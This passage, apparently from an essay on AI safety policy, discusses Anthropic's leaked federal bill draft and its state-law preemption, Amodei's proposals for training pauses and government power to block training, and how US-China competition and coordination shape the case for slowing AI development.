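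Anthropic made the suspicion worse. Before Amodei's final defence of the plan, someone leaked federal legislative text that the company had prepared. In a long post in early December, he admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text in a form that looked like a complete bill, and that its clauses overriding state laws were too broad. He was replying to another advocate of strong rules who doubted that Anthropic would support them. He said that it would, and that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) published a translation of the post in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*.

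This repeated the mistake critics of closed-door work had warned about. The draft would have weakened the state laws Revanur and her allies had won, and they learned of it through a leak. Amodei's correction nominally protects those laws. Advocates independent of the companies could press for the same five measures with less reason for suspicion, provided their funding does not ultimately come from the same people.

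The power to block training has the same drawback as a licensing law, because an administration could use it against companies it disliked. Amodei proposed giving the government this power nine months after it had blacklisted his company.

Amodei's timing may be better than his reception suggests. Parekh notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The party, which Leicht had expected to do little about AI safety, will then be able to pass a bill, though Trump could veto it. If advocates rely on Democratic votes alone, they will repeat the mistake the CAIP advocate saw in Biden's order, and a later Republican government may repeal whatever they win.

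### How they answered the worry about China

Anyone who proposes slowing down has to say what happens if China does not. The July letter proposed developing ways for several countries to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that companies increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary, but none can risk slowing down alone. Countries face the same difficulty. Reliable ways to check whether others are slowing down would make restraint less dangerous, because each government could speed up again if a rival cheated. But such tools are useless until both governments want an agreement.

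Amodei answered that a complete pause was infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted the US to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His plan repeats the national framing that Sears's followers oppose and, like Aschenbrenner's, depends on using a lead to slow down. But Amodei asked for a law requiring companies to use the lead this way, whereas Aschenbrenner trusted a government in a race to do so.

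America's lead over China may be too short for repeated waits of 60 to 90 days. If the four-to-seven-month gap AISI measured in cyber ability is a fair guide, one wait could use up about 30 to 75 per cent of the lead, and a second could use up the rest. This is a rough upper estimate, because companies could keep working by other means during the wait, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to copy. Still, repeated waits would be hard to defend in Washington unless China slowed down too.

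Trump's government was inconsistent about working with China on AI safety. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the US in September, it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. Within days, Trump rejected calls for the two countries to work together on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two governments could agree on a hotline because it requires neither to give anything up, whereas a limit on training would. Neither the employees nor Amodei had found a way to make Trump want such a limit.
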